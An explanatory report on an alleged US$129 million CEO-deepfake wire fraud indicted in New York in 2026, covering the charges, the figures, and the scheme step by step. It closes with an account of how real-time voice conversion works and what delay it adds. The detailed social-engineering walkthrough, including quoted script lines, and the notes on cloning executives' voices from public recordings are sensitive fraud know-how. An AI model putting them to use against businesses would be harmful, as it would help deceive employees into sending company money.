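# The alleged theft of US$129 million (A$190 million) with deepfakes of chief executives

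## What was reported, and where does the $190 million figure come from?

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men they accuse of taking about US$129 million from companies around the world. Prosecutors say the men and their associates posed as chief executives and as lawyers at large law firms, used artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate voices and sometimes faces, and persuaded employees to wire out company money. An Australian magazine later gave the sum in a headline as $190 million, which is roughly the same amount in Australian dollars. The case has not been tried, and all three men are presumed innocent.

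A deepfake is audio, an image or video made with machine learning in which a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes are a recent addition to CEO fraud (also known as fake president fraud), in which someone poses as a senior executive and tricks an employee into paying out company money. Police place CEO fraud in a wider category, business email compromise, which covers frauds that use hacked or imitated business messages to redirect payments. A forged supplier invoice with new bank details also belongs in that category, even if nobody poses as an executive. All of these frauds use social engineering, which means deceiving people instead of breaking into computers.

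The accusations against the three men come from an indictment, a formal accusation by a grand jury. A US federal grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private, with no defence lawyer in the room, and decide whether there is probable cause to believe someone committed a crime. An indictment starts a criminal case but does not prove guilt. A court can keep an indictment secret, or "under seal", while police look for the people it names. That is probably why this one became public in November, although the arrests took place between June and September.

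### From US$129 million to A$190 million

The Australian figure comes from *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million*, published on 17 November 2026 in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The journalist, Denham Sadler, gave the alleged total as "$US129 million ($190 million)". The figure in brackets is a currency conversion, not a separate count of Australian losses. Prosecutors have itemised the losses of six victims, five with headquarters in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. Sadler also mentions frauds against Australian targets, but those are other cases.

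The article's conversion of US$129 million to A$190 million implies an exchange rate of just under 68 US cents to the Australian dollar. The Reserve Bank of Australia recorded a rate of US$0.6742 that afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Dollar Stays Below $0.6750 Ahead of Fed Minutes* (2026). At that rate, US$129 million comes to A$191.3 million, so the headline figure was low by less than one per cent. The article went online at 12.45 p.m., before the bank's 4 p.m. reading, so Sadler presumably used a slightly older rate.

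The Australian dollar was falling at the time, which narrows down how old that rate could have been. *A Bruising Week for the Australian Dollar* (2026), from the Australian bank Westpac, put the currency "deep into the 0.68s" at the end of the week in which the indictment became public. A week later, Westpac's *The Australian Dollar In Search Of A New Floor* (2026) recorded a low of US$0.6770 on Friday 13 November. A rate of 0.685 would have made the total about A$188 million, while Friday's low gives A$190.5 million. The A$190 million figure therefore best fits a rate from the last few days before publication, unless Sadler simply rounded.

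The headline's A$190 million figure is correct at mid-November 2026 exchange rates, but it may differ from what the payments were worth in Australian dollars when the companies made them. The alleged thefts took place over more than a year and a half, so each payment would have to be converted at the exchange rate on the day it was made. Prosecutors will have to defend the US dollar figure in court, not the Australian conversion.

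The headline, "CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million", presents an accusation as fact. So does the caption under the article's main picture, which states that three people "have used" deepfake techniques to defraud businesses. Sadler's text is more careful, attributing the claim to US authorities in the first sentence and using "alleged" for most of what follows. Anyone who saw only the headline would not know that the case has not gone to trial.

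### What the US$129 million consists of

The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), gives the figure as $129 million in its title and "more than $100 million" in its opening paragraph. Further down, prosecutors put the total at "more than $129 million", and US Attorney Jamie McDonald says "approximately $129 million". *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a close reading of the release by the small news site Bot Mutiny, compares these phrases.

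These figures do not conflict, since a sum slightly above $129 million fits them all, and "more than $100 million" is just the loosest description. Press reports also varied. Jonathan Greig's headline for the cybersecurity news site The Record, *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI to help steal more than $100 million* (2026), uses the lowest figure. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) rounds up to "nearly $130 million". Headlines giving $100 million, $129 million, $130 million or A$190 million all refer to the same allegation.

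Prosecutors have broken down only part of the total. They list six losses to the dollar. ABC News, citing the indictment, reports the same six amounts that Bot Mutiny takes from the release.

| Company, as prosecutors describe it | Alleged loss (US$) | Share of US$129 million |
|---|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | 11,578,474 | 9.0% |
| Pet food company, Florida | 5,242,747 | 4.1% |
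| Hospital system, Missouri | 4,829,580 | 3.7% |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | 4,639,918 | 3.6% |
| Hospital system, California | 2,968,497 | 2.3% |
| Bank, Rhode Island | 2,684,580 | 2.1% |
| These six together | 31,943,796 | 24.8% |
| Remainder, not itemised in public | about 97.1 million | 75.2% |

So three quarters of the alleged total has no public breakdown. ABC News ends the list with "among other victims", but doesn't say how many other companies there are. The six losses average about $5.3 million. If the rest were of similar size, the remaining $97 million would mean about 18 more companies, or about 24 in all. That is guesswork, since prosecutors may well have picked the six for size or variety, and a few very large losses would reduce the number.

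According to the indictment, the defendants targeted thousands of companies, the Associated Press reported in *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), published by ABC News. If that is right, and if the number of companies that paid is anywhere near the guess of two dozen, then the great majority of approaches failed, and the total comes from a few companies that lost very large sums.

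One of the failed attempts is public. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that in October 2024 an employee of a large New York investment firm authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, which the firm's operations department stopped at the last moment. The amount is in the same range as the smaller losses in the table. If McDonald is exact in describing the $129 million as money that victims were deceived into "sending", the total should not include this transfer.

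The coverage also mentions a figure of more than $400 million, which does not belong in the total. Prosecutors quote one defendant as boasting that he had laundered that much in three years. They present this as his own claim about his business, and they have not charged anyone with stealing that amount.

The dates also vary slightly between accounts. According to the release, the scheme ran "between 2024 and 2026". ABC News, again citing the indictment, gives a narrower period of July 2024 to February 2026, or about 19 months.

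### The three defendants and the state of the case

The indictment names Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police in Spain arrested Soall on 17 June 2026 and Hazan on 5 August, and police in the United Kingdom arrested Sheetrit on 7 September. When the US Department of Justice announced the charges, its requests to extradite all three were pending. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* mentions a defendant who faces extradition from London, presumably Sheetrit.

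A federal trial in the United States cannot begin in a defendant's absence, so no American jury will hear the evidence until at least one of the three men arrives in New York. Extradition can take months or years. Courts and ministers in Spain and the United Kingdom decide whether to hand the men over, but not whether they are guilty. No extradition ruling, plea or trial date appears to have been reported since the announcement.

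The defence has not yet commented publicly. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately reply to an email from the Associated Press, which could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer. ABC News carried the AP report. The US Attorney's Office noted that Hazan was convicted in New York in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. That case is separate and is not evidence of guilt in this one.

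According to Bot Mutiny, prosecutors allege that Soall mainly played British lawyers on calls with employees, and that Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds. The case is known for its deepfaked chief executives, but neither of these roles involves impersonating one. The charges also cover "co-conspirators" whom prosecutors have not named, and one or more of them may have impersonated the chief executives. Soall may also have done so at times, since "mainly" does not rule it out.

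### Seven counts, none of which depends on AI

Each man faces the same seven counts. Bot Mutiny lists them from the release with the maximum sentence for each:

| Charge | Counts | Maximum per count |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 1 | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 1 | 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | 2 years |
| Money laundering conspiracy | 1 | 20 years |
| Money laundering | 2 | 20 years |

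The 104 years that Greig reports is the total for five counts at 20 years and two at 2 years. ABC News gives "up to 20 years", which is the maximum for a single count. Neither number is a forecast of the actual sentence. A sentence of 104 years would require convictions on every count, the maximum on each, and an order that all the terms run one after another. Federal judges start from advisory guidelines, which in fraud cases depend heavily on the size of the loss. After a conviction, the defence would therefore have good reason to contest the $129 million item by item.

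Wire fraud is an old and very general offence. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, and the use of a wire communication, such as an email, phone call or bank transfer, that crosses a state or national border. For the conspiracy counts, they must prove an agreement to commit the crime. Money laundering means moving the proceeds of certain crimes, for instance to hide where the money came from. None of these offences requires the use of AI, so someone who imitated a chief executive's voice unaided could face all five counts.

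Aggravated identity theft is the offence that comes closest to covering the deepfake itself, but it does not require one either. A person commits it by knowingly using another person's "means of identification", without lawful authority, during and in relation to certain other felonies, including wire fraud. Federal law defines that term to include voice prints and other unique biometric data, so a cloned voice arguably qualifies. The definition also includes a plain name, so an email signed with the real chief executive's name would probably be enough. The other person must be real, so a lawyer the callers had invented would not count, which may be partly why McDonald stated that the men impersonated "real people".

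The US Supreme Court narrowed this offence in *Dubin v. United States* (2023). David Dubin had helped to overcharge Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by overstating the qualifications of the employee who had tested a patient. Prosecutors argued that this was also identity theft because the bill carried the patient's real Medicaid number. The Court disagreed, holding that the misuse of someone's identity must be at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal, and not an incidental feature of how the defendant billed. Dubin had lied about how a service was provided, but the Court explained that the deceit in a fraud case will usually have to concern *who* is involved.

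The New York case, as alleged, seems to fit well. An employee who wires several million dollars because the chief executive seems to have asked for it has been deceived about who is asking. The defence has more room to dispute whose identity each of the two counts concerns, which public accounts leave open, and whether a defendant accused mainly of laundering knew that a real person's identity was in use.

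By statute, each of these two counts carries a two-year sentence, which the judge cannot shorten and must add to the sentence for the underlying fraud. The judge may let the two-year sentences run at the same time.

Prosecutors could win a conviction on every count without showing that any particular call involved a deepfake. They will probably want to present the calls anyway, because the calls explain why employees paid. But most federal cases end in a guilty plea, and if this one does, the AI evidence may never be tested in open court.

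### Why the announcement says "super intelligence"

In the title of its release, the Justice Department says the men used "Super Intelligence", which the text shortens to "SI". According to Bot Mutiny, the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the release. AI researchers and companies usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has suggested that the defendants had such a system. Prosecutors describe the imitation of voices and faces in a scheme that allegedly began in 2024.

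The wording comes from Executive Order 14434, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the announcement. The White House published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's summary for clients, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. The order covers a press release from a US Attorney's Office because it is a public communication of an executive department.

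The order changes the name but keeps the definition that federal law already had for artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, and "super intelligence" in a federal press release of late 2026 is best read as "AI". The order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, but the legal meaning of the terms stays the same until Congress acts.

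Usage has been mixed since the order. More than two months after Trump signed it, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found pages on the State Department and Energy Department websites that used both terms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had meanwhile ordered his state's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

News organisations differed in how they quoted a sentence from the release in which McDonald, the prosecutor, says that "SI technology offers tremendous potential". Information Age spelled out the abbreviation as "Super intelligence" and told its readers about Trump's order. ABC News wrote "AI technology" and began the quotation after those words, so its readers could not tell that McDonald had used another term.

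It is less certain which term the grand jury used. ABC News's own report and the Associated Press report on its site both describe the indictment as about artificial intelligence, but they paraphrase it rather than quote it. The older term would not be surprising, because an indictment is a court filing rather than an agency's public statement, and the order did not affect documents that already existed when Trump signed it. Soall's arrest in June also suggests that American charges of some kind were in place three months earlier.

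### What prosecutors have not disclosed

The biggest gap concerns the technology. Bot Mutiny found no product or tool named in the release, and no account of how the voice or face imitation worked or how often the callers used it. The alleged scheme combined emails, phone calls and video calls, and the Associated Press report on ABC News describes the AI as mimicking the voice "and sometimes the image" of the chief executive. It is not publicly known whether all six itemised losses involved a cloned voice, or whether the fake lawyers had AI help or relied on a script and a confident manner. The claim "deepfakes used to steal $190 million" therefore goes further than the published allegations, which attribute the whole sum to a scheme that used AI but don't specify how much of it deepfakes brought in.

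The victims are anonymous too. Prosecutors give an industry and a state or country for six of them and nothing for the others, so outsiders cannot check the amounts against the companies' accounts or ask employees what they heard. Companies often prefer anonymity because admitting that an employee wired millions of dollars to a stranger is embarrassing and may invite lawsuits.

The release also does not mention whether anyone has recovered any of the money. The $129 million is the amount companies allegedly sent, and the final loss may be smaller. Banks can sometimes freeze or recall a transfer when the victim reports it quickly, and investigators sometimes seize what is left in an account. Prosecutors allege that the group converted the money into cryptocurrency after it arrived, which would have made recovery harder.

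## How did the alleged fraud work, step by step?

On 8 October 2024, an employee of a large investment bank in New York received an email in the name of the bank's chief executive. "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on," the sender wrote. The email came through an electronic signature service. It included a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) and the name of an outside lawyer to phone about a compliance call later that day. According to the indictment, the sender and the lawyer were both impostors and the deal did not exist. The employee authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it.

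The fullest public account of this attempt is *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026) by Markus Brinsa, a consultant who quotes the indictment. Edelson, who reported the case for an Israeli news site, words the email slightly differently, perhaps because his version passed through Hebrew. Both accounts go straight from the email to the lawyer, without mentioning a call with an imitated chief executive at the New York bank. There may well have been one, since prosecutors describe such calls as the usual step after the email. According to Brinsa, the indictment uses the ordinary term "artificial intelligence", unlike the press release.

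### An employee who can approve the payment

The group typically targeted people in accounting with enough authority to approve a large wire transfer, according to Brinsa. An employee without that authority would have to involve someone who had it, and that second person, hearing the story for the first time, might find it odd.

Fraudsters also have reason to avoid the most senior staff. A finance director who talks to the chief executive every day would soon mention the deal. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, reported on nine companies that had lost money to business email compromise. Fraudsters who posed as an executive generally wrote to mid-level employees who had little contact with that executive, according to a summary by the law firm Shearman, *SEC says Cyber Breach may be Violation of Internal Controls* (2018).

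Greig calls the targets in the New York case "lower-level employees", while McDonald, the US Attorney, spoke of deceiving "corporate executives". An accounts employee who can send a few million dollars could fit either description.

### The email and the nondisclosure agreement

Fraudsters who imitate an executive's email often register a web domain that resembles the company's own, and a careful reader or a spam filter may notice the difference. Electronic signature services avoid this problem because they email documents from their own address on behalf of whoever opened the account. Edelson gives DocuSign as an example. Only the account holder's identity is false, and office workers receive such emails routinely. Public accounts of the indictment don't explain why the group used this method, but these are obvious advantages.

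The attached NDA gave the employee a plausible reason to keep quiet. News of a takeover of a listed company can move the share price, and anyone who trades on that news before it is public may be committing a crime. Companies therefore tell only a few people about such deals and ask them to sign confidentiality agreements, as an employee of an investment bank would know better than most.

A takeover story also explains most of what would otherwise look strange about the payment. The recipient is new because the deal is new, the sum is large because companies are expensive, and there is no invoice or purchase order because nobody has bought goods. Even payment instructions from a lawyer are plausible, since law firms often hold money for the parties until a deal closes.

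A confidentiality agreement can help fraudsters avoid detection. In *The NDA Was the Payload* (2026), Chlumecký and Corrons describe a separate but similar attempt on their employer, the security company Gen. Someone posing as a Gen executive contacted a member of the legal team, whom they call David, on WhatsApp. A second impostor, posing as an adviser from the accounting firm PwC, asked David for a private email address. David then received a forged NDA that required him to keep all communication about the supposed acquisition on WhatsApp and personal email, where Gen's email filters could not have scanned it and colleagues would not have seen it.

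David had recognised the fraud early and played along to gather evidence, until the impostors asked for a payment of €626,735.45 to a company in Hong Kong. Gen's researchers found four other people who had received closely related NDAs. These named different companies and advisers, but their rules about communication were much the same.

Signing may also make the next request harder to refuse. For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned women in California and asked them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked each woman to let five or six men spend two hours in her home, classifying her household products. About 53 per cent of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22 per cent of women who had not had the first call. Later studies have usually found a smaller effect, and letting strangers into a home is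 very different from wiring out company money. But in this case too, a small, reasonable request allegedly came before the large one.

### The chief executive on the phone

Prosecutors say that after the email, the group would try to get the employee on a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes their appearance. The supposed chief executive would ask for help with a confidential transaction and refer the employee to the lawyers.

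The call makes the boss's authority felt in person. How much that matters is hard to measure in real frauds, but one experiment comes close. For *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man phone nurses on duty and introduce himself as a doctor they had never met. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, although the label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. Hospital policy barred nurses from acting on such an order by phone. Of 22 nurses, 21 were on their way to give the drug (actually a harmless sugar capsule) when a researcher stopped them. When the team described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

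A title and a confident manner were enough in that study, and no one had to imitate a particular doctor. Nurses also behaved differently from how nurses predicted, which is a reason to be wary of anyone who is sure they would never have sent the money.

Authority seems to weaken over the phone, though. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks. In the version he published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Critics who have studied Milgram's archive argue that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real, which makes the absolute numbers less certain.

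Emma Williams, Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, analysed nine simulated scam emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. They rated each email for its use of authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click on a suspicious link when the email drew on authority. Nine emails is a small sample, and people click on links with far less thought than they give to a payment of millions. The result suggests that authority helps fraudsters, but it doesn't show how much authority raises the chance of a large transfer.

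An imitated voice mainly helps to deceive employees who know what the chief executive sounds like. The attempt on Gen failed when David, who knew the executive, could hear during their first phone conversation that the caller was someone else. A good voice clone might have deceived him, although he had already noticed the unfamiliar phone number, and he later noticed that the impostors had no coherent reason why one Gen company should pay on behalf of another.

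### The lawyer who seems independent

An employee who doubted the chief executive's request would naturally look for someone else who knew about the deal. In the alleged scheme, the false chief executive gave the name of a lawyer at a large international firm as that second contact, and someone from the same group played the lawyer.

The lawyer's knowledge of the deal would have sounded like confirmation on the phone, but it proved nothing, because the employee had reached the lawyer through the supposed chief executive. A second person's account is better evidence only if that person could have contradicted the first. The lawyer could also use a legal authority that a chief executive lacks to explain that the instructions were legal and the secrecy compulsory.

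According to Brinsa's account of the indictment, the group generally used the names of actual lawyers at real firms, often among the 50 largest in the world. An employee who looked up the name would find a genuine profile on the firm's website, probably with a photograph and a list of past takeovers. This would confirm that the lawyer existed, but not that the lawyer was the person on the phone, because only the contact details connected the two, and those came from the impostors. The same search would have exposed an invented lawyer, so an employee who looked up a real one could end up more confident than a colleague who hadn't checked.

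This part of the method is more than a decade old. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, reported in August 2015 that it had recently identified a version of business email compromise in which fraudsters pose as lawyers handling confidential or urgent matters. The SEC found the same combination in 2018, with a false chief executive directing finance staff to a supposed outside lawyer. The fraudsters used the names of a real lawyer and a real firm but gave contact details that led to an accomplice. According to National Law Review, the SEC called these emails "not sophisticated frauds". JD Supra's *SEC Issues Report on Cyber Fraud Against Public Companies, Internal Control Requirements* notes that the nine companies still lost nearly $100 million between them and recovered almost none of it. Some of that money went to fraudsters who had posed as suppliers instead.

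Lawyers can also impose a deadline. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise* (2016) warned that such calls may come at the end of the working day or week, near the time international banks close. An employee then has little time to check before the cut-off, and the bank may not look at the payment again until the next working day. In the New York attempt, the email proposed a compliance call for the same day, which left the recipient a few hours at most between first hearing of the deal and discussing it with a lawyer.

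### The "Lawyer Call" script

Prosecutors say that Soall kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", for his calls posing as a lawyer. According to the US Attorney's Office, he used it to seem like a real attorney. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the script was also designed to convince employees not to discuss the calls with their colleagues.

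In the first of two passages Brinsa quotes, the lawyer says that "confidentiality is a greater priority" for legal and regulatory reasons because the company up for acquisition is publicly listed, and mentions insider trading. The premise is accurate, which makes the case for secrecy easy to accept. But insider trading rules restrict who may trade and who may pass information on. They don't stop an employee from ringing the chief executive back or asking the company's own legal department whether the deal is real.

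The second passage is for an employee who wonders who else knows. The lawyer is to say, "XYZ said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd", and the answer is "not yet". XYZ stands for the chief executive. The placeholder suggests that the script was meant for more than one company, which would fit the claim that the group targeted thousands.

"Not yet" is a clever answer because it gives the employee nobody to consult, but implies that others will hear about the deal soon and that the secrecy is an ordinary matter of timing. If the lawyer named a colleague who had signed, the employee could ask that colleague, and if he said that nobody else would ever know, the employee might start to wonder why.

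The lawyer also says that the chief executive had expected the question, which implies that the two of them have discussed this employee. It makes the doubt seem harmless, as if the boss foresaw it and doesn't mind. An employee who then asked a colleague would be ignoring an answer that seemed to come from the chief executive.

Whoever wrote the script evidently thought a conversation with a colleague was a serious threat to the fraud, and two experiments suggest this was right. In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) repeated the test on nurses, but used Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to other staff. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. The researchers changed both conditions at once, so the familiar drug may explain part of the difference. Milgram's result is clearer. Just 4 of 40 real volunteers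 went on to the maximum shock when two supposed fellow volunteers, who were really working for him, refused to continue.

None of these studies took place in a finance department or involved an NDA. They support the idea that isolated people are easier to pressure, but they can't show how many of the alleged victims would have kept their money if they had spoken to a colleague.

It is also unclear how closely anyone followed the script. Two quoted passages show what a caller planned to say. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as recordings or employees' memories, to connect those words to a particular theft.

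### The wire, in New York and in Rhode Island

By the last step, the employee had signed an agreement, heard about the deal from two apparently separate people and perhaps recognised the chief executive's voice. The lawyer would then tell the employee where to send the money, which would normally be part of a lawyer's job. Prosecutors allege that the accounts belonged to the group and were spread over several countries.

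In New York, the employee did authorise the $2.85 million, but the back office, the staff who check and process transactions, stopped the payment. According to Brinsa, the indictment covers this in half a sentence and gives no reason. A routine check on a new recipient could have caught it, or someone could have found the payment strange.

Prosecutors say the group used the same routine about a month later on the Rhode Island bank, which lost about $2.68 million. The two sums are within 6 per cent of each other. That may be a coincidence, or the group may have chosen amounts that a bank employee could plausibly approve without a senior manager.

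An employee at each bank allegedly believed the story and acted on it. But in New York, the payment then still had to pass people who had never spoken to the chief executive or the lawyer and had signed no NDA. To them, it was presumably just a large transfer to an unfamiliar account. The preparation used to persuade the employee would not have affected them unless the employee repeated the story and vouched for it.

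The Rhode Island bank may have had such staff too. Its back office may have looked at the wire and let it through, or the employee may have had an answer ready when someone asked. One payment was stopped and the other was lost, and there is no public explanation for either. The comparison therefore shows that a check after authorisation can defeat this kind of fraud, but not how often it does.

### Which steps involved AI

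Sources agree that the group allegedly used AI to imitate chief executives, but they are less clear about whether it also used AI to imitate lawyers. The Associated Press report on ABC News opens with the accusation that the men used AI to impersonate both, but its account of the calls mentions AI only for the chief executive. Greig writes that the men also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the press release describes AI imitations of both.

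Imitating the lawyer's voice would probably add little to an ordinary phone call, because the employee had almost certainly never heard the real lawyer speak. But an employee on a video call who had just seen the lawyer's photograph on the firm's website would expect the same face, so a face swap could be useful there. The table follows the usual order of the alleged scheme, although in New York the lawyer's name was already in the first email.

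| Step | What it achieves | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an employee who can approve large wires | Avoids the need to persuade a second person | None alleged, none needed |
| Send an email in the chief executive's name through a signature service | Makes the request look like routine business | None alleged, none needed |
| Attach an NDA | Gives a reason for secrecy and obtains a first small commitment | None alleged, none needed |
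| Hold a phone or video call as the chief executive | Adds the authority of a familiar voice or face | Yes, as alleged: the voice, and sometimes the image |
| Refer the employee to a real lawyer's name at a real firm | Survives a web search | None alleged, none needed |
| Hold a call as the lawyer | Seems to confirm the deal and discourages questions to colleagues | Alleged, but with little detail; useful mainly on video |
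| Give the account details and ask for the wire | Moves the money | None alleged, none needed |

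## How can a voice or a face be imitated during a live call?

The public record doesn't name the software that callers allegedly used in the New York case. Published research shows what software for imitating voices and faces can do and roughly when it became fast enough for a conversation.

The technique best suited to a phone call is voice conversion, which changes a speaker's live speech into another person's voice while keeping the words and timing. StreamVC, a system that researchers published in 2024, did this with a delay of 70.8 milliseconds (ms), according to a comparison in *RT-VC* (2025). The technique therefore existed at about the time the alleged thefts began, also in 2024. It is less clear whether fraudsters could have obtained anything as good, since most of the highly optimised systems, including StreamVC and RT-VC, remain closed-source, according to *Zero-VC* (2026).

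### Separating the words from the voice

Voice conversion is one form of voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. The other main form is text-to-speech cloning, in which software reads written text aloud in the copied voice.

Text-to-speech suits a voicemail or a prepared message better than a conversation. Typing a reply takes several seconds, unless the caller has written it in advance or a chatbot composes it. The output of the newest systems also varies at random and occasionally departs from the text. According to King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, developers usually catch these errors by running the output through a speech recogniser. On a live call, that check would add to the delay. With voice conversion, the caller talks normally and can interrupt, hesitate or answer an unexpected question.

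Converting one voice into another is difficult because a recording mixes what someone says with how that person sounds. Pitch, for instance, depends on both the speaker's throat and which word the speaker stresses. Early systems learned from recordings of both people saying the same sentences, which a fraudster would probably have struggled to get from a chief executive. Current systems don't need matching sentences.

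They start with an encoder, which works much like a speech recogniser and extracts the content of the caller's speech. In most systems, the encoder estimates which speech sounds each brief slice of audio might contain, perhaps with an 80 per cent chance of a "b" and a 15 per cent chance of a "p", and passes on these probabilities instead of text. If it wrote out the words, one mistake could change the meaning of a sentence. Using probabilities avoids many serious errors, though slightly more of the caller's own voice remains. A decoder then builds new speech from this content and a description of the voice to copy.

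That description is usually a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents a voice. It comes from a neural network trained to tell people apart by their speech. The network learns to give similar lists to two recordings of the same person and different lists to recordings of different people. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the list has 192 numbers. The software computes the list once, before the conversation starts, and reuses it for every slice of speech.

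Their system also uses a more detailed record of how the sample sounds. To test the embedding's contribution, the researchers removed it and compared the converted speech with the real person's, using a speaker recognition model that scores very similar voices close to 1. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.61 on a Chinese test. Fifteen listeners rated the full system's English output 3.98 out of 5 for similarity to the target. They didn't rate pairs of genuine recordings, so it is hard to know how close 3.98 is to the score those would get.

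A speaker embedding captures only part of what makes someone recognisable. King explains that the networks behind it rely mainly on cues from the shape of the vocal tract, and generally miss accent and personal habits of rhythm and intonation. Most conversion systems copy the caller's timing and shift the pitch into the target's range. If the caller has the wrong accent or pauses in odd places, the imitated chief executive may therefore do the same. *StyleStream 2.0* (2026) presents a system that also converts accent and emotion, but it takes much longer to respond.

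### A few seconds of audio, and where it comes from

Much recent research on text-to-speech aims to copy a voice from one short sample, often three seconds long. VALL-E, King's main example, learned how human voices vary from about 50,000 hours of speech, so the sample only has to indicate which voice to produce.

King is sceptical about how much a model can learn from three seconds of speech. VALL-E failed to reproduce Scottish accents in its published demonstrations, which suggests to him that it can only produce the kinds of speech in its training data. Three seconds seems to be enough to make a voice sound similar, at least if the training data included voices of that type, but not to copy faithfully how somebody talks.

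More audio of the person being imitated helps, though perhaps only a little. In *MeanVC*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave their voice conversion system extra training on recordings of four people whose voices it was to copy, and the similarity score rose only from 0.681 to 0.696. That score also comes from a speaker recognition model, which is likely to overlook accent and rhythm, so a close colleague might notice more improvement than the score reflects.

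Chief executives of listed companies supply far more than three seconds of recorded speech. Most hold an earnings call with investors every quarter, and the company usually publishes a recording. Their answers to analysts' questions are especially useful for imitation because they are unrehearsed, and so closer to how the executive would speak on the phone. Heads of unlisted companies and hospital systems may not hold such calls, but many give conference talks or interviews.

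Public recordings have a drawback, because VALL-E copies the acoustics of its sample along with the voice. If the sample is a speech in an echoing hall, the imitated chief executive could sound as if they were in a similar hall during the call.

### How much delay voice conversion adds

A live system must collect a short slice of speech before converting it, and often waits a little longer to capture the sound that follows. Then it computes the new voice and sends it over the network. Zheng and colleagues use slices of 120 ms, plus 20 ms to blend each slice into the next and 100 ms of look-ahead. The wait is therefore 240 ms, and computing the new voice takes another 58 ms on a graphics card.

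Shorter slices reduce the wait but give the model less context. When Ma and colleagues cut theirs from 160 to 80 ms, a speech recogniser got 10 per cent of Chinese characters wrong, up from 5 per cent. Other designs avoid much of this waiting. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a total delay of 77.1 ms, and *Zero-VC* describes a system that works on 20 ms at a time without look-ahead, though that figure excludes computing time.

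Whether people would notice the delay depends on the rest of the call. In *One-way transmission time* (2003), the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, says that a delay of up to 150 ms in each direction has little effect on most conversations, and advises network planners to stay below 400 ms. Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages for *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) and found an average gap of about 200 ms.

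The table adds these delays together, assuming that the call takes 100 ms in each direction, which is plausible for a good internet connection, and that the caller needs 200 ms to start answering. The last column shows how long an employee would wait between finishing a question and hearing the reply. Conversion adds to that wait only once, because only the impostor's voice goes through the software.

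| System | Waiting for sound (ms) | Computing (ms) | Conversion delay (ms) | One-way delay with the call (ms) | Silence before a reply (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| *RT-VC* | 47 | 14 | 61 | 161 | 461 |
| Guo and colleagues | not separated | not separated | 77 | 177 | 477 |
| Ma and colleagues | 160 | 52 | 212 | 312 | 612 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 240 | 58 | 298 | 398 | 698 |
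| *StyleStream 2.0* | not separated | not separated | 520 | 620 | 920 |

The fastest two systems come close to the 150 ms guideline and lengthen the silence by less than a tenth of a second. Only the system that also converts accent and emotion goes well past 400 ms. These are the developers' own measurements on different machines, and microphones and calling software would add some delay. Still, the hardware was fairly ordinary. RT-VC ran on an Apple M3 chip, which is sold in laptops, and Ma and colleagues used a single processor core.

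A noticeable pause may not make a listener suspect a machine. In *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions of "trouble" in conversation* (2006), Felicia Roberts, Alexander Francis and Melanie Morgan report that people who listened to short exchanges thought the speaker less willing to agree when the gap before the reply was longer. An employee who notices delayed replies on a call might think the chief executive is distracted or annoyed, or blame the connection.

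### Swapping a face or animating a photograph

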